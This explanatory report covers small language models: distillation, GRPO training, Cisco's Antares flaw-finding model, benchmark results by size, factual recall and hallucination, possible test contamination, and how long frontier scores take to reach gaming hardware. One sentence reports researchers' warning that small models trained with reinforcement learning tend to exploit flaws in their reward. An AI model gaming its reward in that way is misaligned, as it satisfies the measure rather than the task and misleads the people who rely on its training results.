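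The re-estimate is more trustworthy because it fits the recovered data better and implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. Their published constants imply about 70. The re-estimate is still uncertain, because the standard error on B alone is 1,293 and none of the original models was trained on more than 500 billion tokens, so 40 trillion is an extrapolation by a factor of 80. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further the predicted models were in compute from the fitted ones. The safest conclusion is that extra text can replace some parameters, with diminishing returns, and that this is much easier at 27B than at 7B.

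The formula also assumes that the kind of text and the training method stay the same. Gemma 4 E2B scored 67.4% on a multilingual version of MMLU, about the same as Chinchilla, which has fourteen times as many parameters, scored on the original. Better text and training methods can therefore raise a small model to a level that more of the same text may not.

### Getting more from each stored parameter

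Some of the improvement comes from the model's design. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30B model for home computers. Before training it, Meta compared ordinary designs with mixture-of-experts designs that would fit in the same 32 GB of memory. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that the ordinary designs made 2 to 2.5 times better use of the training compute. Mixture-of-experts models generate text faster, as the bandwidth formula predicts, but they leave most of their parameters idle at each step, which is a poor use of memory when memory is the tightest limit.

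Nanbeige4.2-3B runs each token through the same 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra memory for weights, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. The second pass helps to explain why the model generated text so slowly for its size on an iPhone.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In the simplest form, the developer collects a set of problems and has the teacher write out its reasoning and answer for each. The student then trains on these texts as it would on any other training data. It predicts each token of the teacher's solution from the problem and the preceding tokens, and the training program adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's token more likely.

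Training a model on another model's answers can work with very little data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used answers from DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, to 920 problems from past American mathematics competitions. R1 got 85.4% right, and the researchers kept its wrong solutions in the training set.

DeepSeek, the company that made R1, had shown results from a larger training set in January 2025. It trained existing Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, in sizes including 1.5B, 7B, 8B, 14B and 32B, on R1's outputs, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The Qwen models were trained on about 800,000 selected samples. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared them with Qwen2.5 models trained on s1K, a carefully chosen set of 1,000 worked solutions. MATH is a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, and AIME is a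 much harder school competition.

| Size | MATH, 1,000 examples | MATH, 800,000 examples | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 43% | 82% | 7% | 40% |
| 7B | 74% | 88% | 10% | 37% |
| 14B | 79% | 90% | 23% | 59% |
| 32B | 87% | 91% | 37% | 83% |

On MATH, a thousand examples gave the 32B model most of the gain from the larger set, but the 1.5B model needed the larger set. This is probably because a larger model already has most of the necessary skills and only has to learn to reason at length, while a very small one has to learn more of the mathematics from the examples. On AIME, the larger set improved scores substantially at every size. An AIME paper has only 15 questions, so small differences, such as the 1.5B model's lead over the 7B one, mean little. The two groups of models also started from somewhat different versions of Qwen2.5, so they differ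 in more than the number of examples.

DeepSeek also trained a 32B model directly with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method it had used for R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the distilled 32B model did significantly better on every benchmark. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more effective way to improve a small model and takes less computing power. But distillation transfers abilities that a larger model already has, and DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

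Muse Glimmer shows how far the technique has developed since then. Its teacher is Muse Spark, Meta's large closed model, and distillation starts with the very first stage of training. Suppose a training text reads "the patient has a fever and a cough". An ordinary model learns only that "cough" came next. Muse Glimmer also learned from the probabilities that Muse Spark gave to the 256 likeliest next tokens, perhaps 40% for "cough", 20% for "rash" and 15% for "headache". Each token of text therefore carries much more information. The training program minimises the difference between the two models' predictions:

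difference = sum over tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Meta used only this measure for the first 95% of this stage, then switched to ordinary next-token training to correct the bias from ignoring tokens outside the top 256.

In the next stages, Meta added worked reasoning and examples of tool use, many of them written by Muse Spark. But when a student that has only seen its teacher's solutions makes a mistake, it ends up in a situation its training never covered. Meta therefore had Muse Glimmer write its own attempts, while Muse Spark supplied its probabilities for each next token given what the student had written so far. This method, called on-policy distillation, teaches the student to recover from its own errors. A final round of reinforcement learning gave better results when this stage came before it.

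The resulting model beats Qwen3.6-27B on several tests of tool use, such as MCPAtlas (75.5 to 62.5), but loses on others, including a test of command-line work (51.7 to 60.7). So even using a frontier model as the teacher doesn't guarantee the best model of a given size.

Distillation is also cheap compared with training the teacher. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that a Swiss project added smaller models to its Apertus family for less than 20% of what the teacher had cost to train. Matching the teacher's probabilities requires close access to the teacher, which usually means owning it or having its weights, but an outsider can collect written answers from any model that is open to the public and train on those.

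### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task and the training program rewards the good ones. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, as with math problems that have known answers or code that has to pass a test.

Small models often train with a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each a reward. The training program then works out how far each attempt is above or below the group's average:

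advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one is right, earning rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The program makes the tokens in the right attempt more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If all four attempts earn the same reward, no attempt is above or below average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

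Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train models with 1.5B, 4B and 7B parameters on one server with eight data-centre cards. After training on school-level word problems, scores on other mathematics benchmarks rose in 58 of 72 comparisons, or about 80%, though that count includes very small gains. After similar training on multiple-choice science questions, scores on related tests rose in only 28 of 72, or 39%.

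| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, distilled from R1 | MATH-500 | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| 1.5B, distilled from R1 | AIME 2026 | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| 4B Nemotron | GSM-Plus | 9.1% | 20.3% |
| 4B Nemotron | AIME 2026 | 0% | 0% |
| 7B DeepSeek chat model | MATH-500 | 15.0% | 16.1% |

These figures are for groups of 16 attempts. The 1.5B model that DeepSeek had already distilled scored far higher on MATH-500 than an older 7B chat model, both before and after the extra training. At this size, the starting model matters much more than a short round of reinforcement learning.

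The training also seems to make small models more reliable at what they can already do, rather than giving them many new abilities. On MetaMathQA, another mathematics set, the 7B model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 66.9% to 73.1%, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts barely changed, from 90.7% to 91.8%. On the science questions in MMLU-STEM, its single-attempt score rose slightly, but its five-attempt score fell from 68.8% to 63.6%, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. Ghosh and colleagues warn that small models are especially prone to this loss of variety, to forgetting earlier skills, and to exploiting flaws in the reward.

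### Fine-tuning for one narrow task

A developer who needs only one ability can concentrate a small model's training on it. A common method called LoRA keeps the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on for each large grid of weights. For a grid of 2,048 by 2,048, which holds 4.2 million numbers, a typical add-on has about 66,000.

*Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) applied a variant of this method to models with 135M to 3B parameters, using a computing budget based on a single modest data-centre card. Accuracy on a set of short sorting, counting and extraction questions rose by 5.6 to 26.9 points. The test had only 108 questions, built from the same templates as the training set, so it shows how well the models learned a fixed format but gives little evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar requests.

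Antares, a security model that the American company Cisco released in July 2026, is a more demanding example. Its task is to find which files in a software project contain a known type of security flaw. It receives a general description of the flaw type, searches the project with up to 15 read-only commands, and lists the files that may contain the flaw. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) quotes a Cisco executive who compares using a frontier model for such work to taking a private jet to the corner shop.

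In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) started from small general models made by IBM, which scored almost zero. They first trained these models on examples of security reasoning and code searches, using gpt-oss-120B, a larger open-weight model, as the teacher for the reasoning. They then used GRPO on real projects with known flaws, mainly rewarding the models for naming the right files. Both stages ran on a single server with eight GPUs.

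Their test has 500 tasks. Its main score, F1, combines the share of files named by the model that are actually flawed with the share of all flawed files that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | undisclosed | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | 3B | 0.223 |
| Antares-1B | 1B | 0.209 |
| Antares-1B before reinforcement learning | 1B | 0.188 |
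| GLM-5.2 | 753B | 0.186 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 0.101 |
| Semgrep, a conventional code scanner | – | 0.086 |

The 1B model came close to GPT-5.5, but every model did badly on this test. Only about a quarter of the files the 1B model named were right, and it found fewer than a quarter of the flawed ones. It did best on projects under 100 KB, scoring 0.84, but there were only 20 of these. GPT-5.5 did better than the 1B model on projects above 10 MB, which made up nearly half the test. GPT-5.5 improved modestly when allowed 30 commands instead of 15, but did much worse with 100. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.284 in its own agent software, which could start helper agents and had no limit on commands.

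The clearest advantage of specialisation is cost. Running all 500 tasks cost less than $1 with the 3B version, compared with $141 for GPT-5.5 and about $1,658 for Claude Opus 4.6. Cisco kept the 3B version for internal use and published the 350M and 1B versions. Cisco's terms forbid offensive use of the published models, because a tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

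Antares does much less than a general model. It names files but does not point to the faulty lines or repair them. SiliconANGLE reports that Cisco presents it as an aid to the first pass of a security review, with human review and other kinds of testing still necessary. But the training did no visible harm on tasks close to its own. Antares-1B scored 64.2% at finding the files behind ordinary software bugs, slightly better than the 32B version of Qwen3. On a general test of using software tools, it scored 26.3 overall, compared with 24.7 for the IBM model it came from, and the score on multi-step tasks rose from 16.9 to 40.8. The much larger Qwen3.5-9B scored 38.1 overall. Neither test covers general knowledge, conversation or writing, where a narrow model would be most likely to have lost ability.

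Other specialised models have done worse outside their own task. CodeScout-14B, trained to find the files behind ordinary bugs, scored 68.6% on that task but only 0.044 on Cisco's security test. Two earlier security models of about 8B parameters, Foundation-Sec-8B and DeepHat, scored zero on the multi-step part of the tool test. Vijay and colleagues say such models can answer questions about security but cannot search a real project.

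## Benchmark tests: what small models do well and where they fail

General-purpose small models now answer short questions in mathematics and science nearly as well as much larger ones, but the small models recall far fewer facts and rarely finish tasks that take dozens of steps. An overall score doesn't show these differences, though it does show how much ability rises with size.

### Overall scores by size

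Artificial Analysis combines the results of its tests into one number, the Progress Index. The table's November scores for models under 4B come from the firm's *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*. The December scores come from *小型开放权重 AI 模型比较(4B-40B)*, the Chinese edition of the firm's table of small models.

| Model | Parameters | November 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
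| Exaone 4.0 1.2B | 1.3B | 171 | – |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7B | 216 | – |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7B | 242 | – |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7B | 263 | 256 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 254 | 253 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27B | 303 | – |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33B | 306 | 299 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26B | – | 300 |
| Qwen4 35B A3B | 35B (3B active) | – | 300 |

Larger models usually score higher, but a recent model can beat an older one four times its size. K2 Horizon 7B scored above Gemma 4 31B, which Google released in April, though it was 40 points below Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen4 35B A3B, one of the two leaders in December, has only 3 billion active parameters, so it should run at a usable speed on a 32 GB laptop.

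Scores from different dates are not comparable, because the firm refits the index as new results come in. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the same approach for a similar index. In its usual form, the method assumes that:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer program fits C, D and s to all the results at once. If new results suggest that a test is easier than it seemed, the program lowers D, and the models that did well on that test lose some of their estimated ability. Nanbeige4.3-33B dropped seven points between the two dates in this way. Comparing Qwen4's 300 in December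 with Qwen3.8 27B's 303 in November would make Qwen4 look weaker, but the December table ranks Qwen4 higher.

These tables cover only small models. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of harder tests, is more useful for comparing them with the frontier. In March 2026, the firm's *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scores of 9 at 0.8B, 16 at 2B, 27 at 4B and 32 at 9B. A month later, its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) used the same version of the index and gave the 27B model 42, the 397B model 45 and the best closed models 57. Scores therefore rose 33 points between 0.8B and 27B, but only three more between 27B and 397B.

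Small models also need to generate more tokens to reach their scores. The 9B model generated about 260 million tokens over the whole index, compared with 57 million for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the two leaders. If that takes too long, the user can switch reasoning off, but this lowers the score. In November's Progress Index, Qwen3.8 27B scored 262 without reasoning, one point below K2 Horizon 7B.

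By August, Qwen3.8 27B had caught up with some much larger models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It scored 52, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind the 753B GLM-5.2 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

### Mathematics, science and following instructions

Small models do best on short questions with a definite answer. In Artificial Analysis's August 2026 phone tests, Nanbeige4.2-3B solved 96% of the high-school competition problems in MATH-500. A frontier model could score at most four points higher, and the firm no longer uses the test for large models.

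GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. People with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67%, and Qwen3.5 9B had the best phone-class result, 79%. At full size on a server, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B both scored 86%. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.5 9B reached the phone tests' 16,000-token limit on 29% of its attempts, and the firm counts unfinished answers as wrong.

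Following exact instructions is harder for small models. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* describes IFBench as 294 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word count or format. A response passes only if it meets every requirement. LFM2.5-2.6B scored 59%, the best of any model that ran on the iPhone, while Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B each scored 76%. A program that depends on a phone-class model for exact formatting therefore has to check the model's output.

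Older models of around 1B parameters struggle even with simple questions. Cersosimo gave nine models 1,085 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a message is urgent or which option lists all the email addresses in a passage. Qwen Coder 3B got 76% right, SmolLM2 1.7B got 43%, and OLMo2 1B got 34%. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, and answering "A" every time would have scored 38%. OLMo2 1B still gave its answer in the required format 99% of the time, so correct formatting is little evidence that an answer is right.

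Newer models of this size score higher. MiniCPM5-1B averaged 45 on the five phone tests, compared with 63 for the best models. LFM3-1.7B outscored several 3B and 4B models on the Progress Index.

### Tools, code and long documents

The differences between model sizes are larger when a model has to act as well as answer. The table shows how Google's Gemma 4 models scored on tests that Artificial Analysis ran. The figures come from Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Non-reasoning)* and *Gemma 4 12B (Reasoning)* and, for the 31B model, from Doubleword, which sells access to AI models.

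| Test | E4B, no reasoning | 12B, reasoning | 31B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 55% | 75% | 86% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 4% | 38% | 43% |
| Customer support with tools (τ²-Bench Telecom) | 26% | 36% | 65% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench Hard) | 8% | 18% | 36% |
| Long documents (AA-LCR) | 18% | – | 60% |

The 12B and 31B models are the fairest to compare because both used reasoning. The larger model was only 5 points better at writing short pieces of scientific code, but it completed twice as many command-line tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the command-line test has 44 tasks, such as recovering files or setting up a web server, and the model works as an agent for up to 100 rounds. In the support test, the model works with a simulated customer to fix a phone problem and passes only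 if the phone works at the end.

Small models had overtaken some older frontier models on command-line work by April. Gemma 4 31B scored 36% on Terminal-Bench Hard, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting.

Small models are better at single tool calls. The phone tests include 640 tasks in which the model must pick the right tool and fill in its inputs, complete a short job over several turns, or recognise that none of the tools fits. Qwen3.5 9B scored 77% and Nanbeige4.2-3B 76%.

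In the long-document test, models answer questions that require combining information from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of text. The E4B model scored 18%, which suggests that a phone-class model is a poor choice for this task, even when the text and its cache fit in memory.

### Long tasks and how errors add up

Phone-class models score close to zero on tasks that take hundreds of steps. Artificial Analysis left two tests of this kind out of its phone benchmarks because small models finish the tasks too rarely for the scores to show differences between them.

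Larger small models do better but remain far behind the frontier. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* shows that Alibaba's hosted version of its 35B model ended with $463, while the best model ended with $16,843. The gap on Epoch AI's general capability index is much smaller, at 144 to 173.

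Newer versions of the Intelligence Index give more weight to long tasks. Gemma 4 31B scored 39 on the April version but only 4 on version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B*. Factual recall and avoiding wrong answers together make up 15% of the new index. If the model does about as well on these as it did on the older recall test, they account for roughly 3 of its 4 points, leaving about one for everything else, mostly long projects in office work, programming and science. Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 in November, so small models can make some progress on such tasks.

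Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference between short and long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. Then:

chance of finishing = p^n

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps before the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 |
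| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

On a test of single steps, a model that is right 95% of the time scores almost as well as one that is right 99% of the time, but the second is about 60 times as likely to complete a 100-step task in which every step must be right.

The same formula can be used to estimate per-step accuracy from the Gemma results. If every command-line task took 20 equally hard steps, the 31B model's score of 36% would mean that it got 95% of steps right, and the E4B model's score of 7.6% would mean that it got 88% right. That difference of 7 percentage points per step would produce an almost fivefold difference in completed tasks.

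Real tasks are easier than this because a model can notice and fix its mistakes. If the 95% model fixed four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps would leave an error uncorrected, and its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 0.6% to 37%. But a mistake can also make later ones more likely, as when a model misreads a file and bases its next ten steps on the misreading. So an agent's ability to check its own work may matter more than a slightly higher score on single questions.

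Repeated attempts also help, if successes can be identified. A model that completes a task 7.6% of the time would succeed at least once in ten tries 55% of the time, if the attempts were independent. They usually aren't, because a model tends to fail the same task for the same reason. But repeated attempts cost little on a computer the user already owns, and when the output is a program, it is easy to check whether it runs or crashes.

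### Factual recall

Small models are weakest at recalling facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The model answers from memory and may decline. "Accuracy" is the share of all questions it gets right. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partly correctly or not at all. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

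Qwen3.5 4B had an accuracy of 12.8% and a hallucination rate of 80%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 80% of the questions it didn't get right. For every 100 questions, it got about 13 right and 70 wrong, for a net score of −57, and declined or partially answered the other 17.

| Model | Intelligence Index, spring 2026 | Net recall score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | −56 |
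| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | −42 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 | −30 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 42 | −10 |

The 27B model matched GPT-5 overall but did much worse on recall. Better training doesn't seem to improve recall much. The 4B model scored 9 points higher on the Intelligence Index than the previous generation's 4B model, a 50% increase, but its recall accuracy rose only from 12.7% to 12.8%.

Current frontier models score far higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on a newer version of the test with the easiest questions removed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Gemma 4 31B scored 20% on the original, easier version and that Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, scored 40%.

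Hallucination depends much less on size. LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%, one of the lowest of any model, while Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score of 67 imply a rate of about 57%. Claude Fable 5.2 still gives far fewer wrong answers than a typical small model because it can answer so many more of the questions. Developers can train a small model to decline when it would otherwise guess, and some have done so. Among phone-class models, LFM2.5-2.6B avoided a wrong answer on 79% of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 1% for one version of Qwen3.5 9B. A small model that declines most questions is safer to rely on, but users still have to find the missing facts elsewhere.

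### How many facts a parameter can hold

A model can apply one method of reasoning to many problems, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately. For example, it cannot deduce the year a particular museum opened. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes log2(500), or about 9 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many such bits a model can store. They trained models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate exactly how much information the text contained. A birth date, for example, was one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. They then compared the amount of information a model could reproduce with its number of parameters.

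In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Quantizing the trained models to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but quantizing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. That figure covers everything a model memorizes about its training data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts the model could use to answer questions.

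| Condition | Bits per parameter | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All memorised data | 3.6 | 14.4 billion bits | 97 billion bits |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 8 billion bits | 54 billion bits |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 4 billion bits | 27 billion bits |
| After 4-bit quantization | 0.7 | 2.8 billion bits | 19 billion bits |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, a 4B model could hold at least 57% of that. After 4-bit quantization, it could hold about 20%, or 2.8 billion bits (350 MB). That is enough for roughly 58 million of the invented biographies at 48 bits each, not counting the names.

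Real models do worse because their parameters also store grammar, programming and reasoning, and because most of their training text does not come from encyclopedias. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, a model's capacity for facts it had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. When they added a marker to the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, capacity fell only by a factor of 2. Developers can therefore improve a small model's recall by choosing and labelling its training text well, within the limit set by its size.

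Mixture-of-experts models store facts across all their parameters, including the inactive ones. In the same experiments, a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. At that ratio, a 35B model with 3B active parameters could hold about as much as an ordinary 27B model.

Tests of published models also find that recall depends mainly on size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted line puts accuracy at about 34% for 4B parameters, 47% for 27B and 72% for a trillion. GPT-5.5 scored 83%.

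Li also looked for improvement over time in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If recall had improved as fast as reasoning, the rise would have been about 1.3 points a month. Part of the link between size and accuracy is built into the test, because Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly large models could answer them and dropped those that didn't fit the pattern. The lack of progress is a more convincing finding, because Artificial Analysis used different questions and also found no improvement between two generations of Qwen's 4B model.

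Reasoning helps only a little. Among 30 models that Li tested with and without reasoning, it raised scores by an average of 2.3 points overall but gave no improvement on the most obscure questions.

### What search and other tools can fix

The obvious remedy for missing facts is to look them up. Li cites 2023 work by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieving a document worked for obscure subjects that the models couldn't recall on their own. The documents can be stored offline. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of plain text at six characters a word, which fits easily on a laptop's disk. Similarly, a calculator removes the arithmetic errors a model makes when it doesn't reason step by step.

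A model that decides when to search has to recognise when it doesn't know the answer. Qwen3.5 9B answered 14.7% of the recall questions correctly, gave wrong answers to 82% of the rest, and declined or partly answered the others. If it searched only for those others, and every search succeeded, its accuracy would rise to just 30%. A model with a search tool may search more often than this, but it is safer to have the software search for every factual question.

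The model also has to write a suitable query, choose a reliable result and find the answer in it. The scores on tool use and long documents suggest that a 30B model can often do this, but that a model small enough to run on a phone needs to be given short, well-chosen passages.

Search is least useful when someone needs background knowledge to know what to look for. On the GPQA questions, for example, skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%, about half the experts' score. A small model with a search engine has a similar problem when it must notice that a plan is unrealistic or a source is out of date. Search also helps little with long tasks, which are often difficult because they require many decisions without a serious mistake.

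### Are small models tuned to the tests?

Many people suspect that small models score high because they were trained on the test questions or close copies of them. MATH-500, GPQA and IFBench are public, so this could happen by accident as well as on purpose. Private questions and newly written exams are the best way to check.

The recall test has both public and private questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between the two sets of scores, and the average model did 0.2 points worse on the public questions. Developers have apparently gained nothing from access to the public questions. But small models do badly on this test, so the finding doesn't show whether public questions have inflated their much better results in mathematics.

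Results on a new mathematics exam give more reason for suspicion. The 1.5B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 40% on an earlier AIME paper in one study. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the model on the 2026 paper, before training it further, it scored only 1.3%. Training on old exam questions could explain some of this drop. Different test settings probably explain some of it too, since the model also scored 11 points lower in their tests on MATH problems, which were not new.

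Good results on the public phone tests don't always carry over to other tests either. LFM2.5-2.6B shared first place in August but scored only 171 on November's Progress Index, level with a model half its size. Much of its phone result came from its tendency to decline questions, and on the other four measures alone, three other models would have ranked above it.

Private tasks make up at least 35% of the current Intelligence Index, so leaked questions alone can't easily explain why Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on it while the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B scores 4. Some of the recent progress in small models is therefore real, though old public tests probably exaggerate it. Cersosimo recommends that anyone choosing a small model write test questions for the intended job and compare several models on them, which also avoids leaked questions.

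## How long frontier performance takes to reach consumer hardware

A gaming PC can often run a model that matches scores only data-centre models could reach a year earlier. The lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and a model of a given class matching it. On general tests, the lag for models that fit on one gaming graphics card appears to be roughly six months to a year. The exact figure depends on the test, the class of model and several choices in the method.

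### How to measure a lag

To measure a lag, a researcher picks a test and a score, then compares the dates on which a frontier model and a model in the chosen class first reached that score. Epoch AI published a table of dated scores with its August 2025 study of gaming graphics cards, which makes it easy to work through an example.

The first model in the table to score at least 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, was OpenAI's o1, dated 5 December 2024, which scored 75%. The first one small enough to run on a gaming card was EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, dated 15 July 2025, which scored 74%. The lag is 222 days, or 7.3 months.

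A small change in the chosen score can greatly change the measured lag, and one percentage point on this test is only two questions. No small model in the table had reached 75% by August 2025, so the lag at that score was still growing. The next table applies the same calculation to four small models from Epoch AI's data.

| Small model | Score | First frontier model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
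| Phi-3 Medium, 14B (April 2024) | 33% | Claude 2, 35% (July 2023) | 9.4 months |
| Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | 36% | GPT-4 Preview, 42% (November 2023) | 7.6 months |
| Phi-4, 14B (December 2024) | 57.5% | o1-mini, 60% (September 2024) | 3.0 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 74% | o1, 75% (December 2024) | 7.3 months |

Single cases vary too much to be a good guide, so most studies average over many scores or many days. The measured lag also depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement would add almost four months to any lag that starts with o3.

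A measured lag covers only the performance levels that small models on consumer hardware have already matched. Even if the lag averages eight months, small models may take much longer to match some of what frontier models can do today, or may never match it at their present size.

### Six to twelve months for a gaming card

Epoch AI compared frontier models with the best open-weight models that fit on NVIDIA's top gaming card of the time. It set the size limit at 28B parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40B for its successor, the RTX 5090. For each of four measures, it fitted one straight line to the best frontier scores over time and another to the best small-model scores. It then calculated the average distance between the lines in months.

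| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | a broad and difficult multiple-choice exam | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | people's votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

The Intelligence Index included GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro at the time, so the three shorter lags partly repeat each other. LM Arena is the most independent measure. Visitors to the site ask whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use, in which:

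chance of winning a vote = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead in points ÷ 400))

GPT-5 led Epoch AI's table with 1,461 points, and the best small model, a 30B version of Qwen3, had 1,382. By the formula, that gap means voters would prefer GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time. A lag of about a year on this measure can therefore mean a fairly modest difference in ordinary conversation. Small models were also catching up, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80.

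The longer lag on LM Arena may mean that developers find it easier to prepare a small model for exam questions than for the open-ended questions users ask. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmark scores indicate.

The size limits are also debatable. Part of the small models' progress comes from raising the limit from 28B to 40B, since EXAONE 4.0 32B would have exceeded the older card's limit. The best model within 28B, the 14B Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, scored 69%. But Epoch AI estimated memory use cautiously, setting aside 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 1 GiB, and a model with twice as many layers of the same kind would need about 2 GiB. A 32B model takes up about 18 GB at 4 bits, so it can run on a 24 GB card if the conversation is short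 enough. Reasoning models are harder to fit because they can write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer.

Epoch AI gives three reasons for the short lag: developers of open-weight models have scaled up about as fast as developers of closed ones, distillation works well, and gaming cards have improved. The better cards help new buyers less now that prices have risen so much.

### The lag in late 2026

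Epoch AI's table stops in August 2025. For newer models, we calculated the lags below by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as each one.

| Score | First closed model to reach it | Small model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | o3 (April 2025) | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (February 2026) | 10.3 months |
| 86% on GPQA Diamond | Grok 4, 87% (July 2025) | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | 8.8 months or less |
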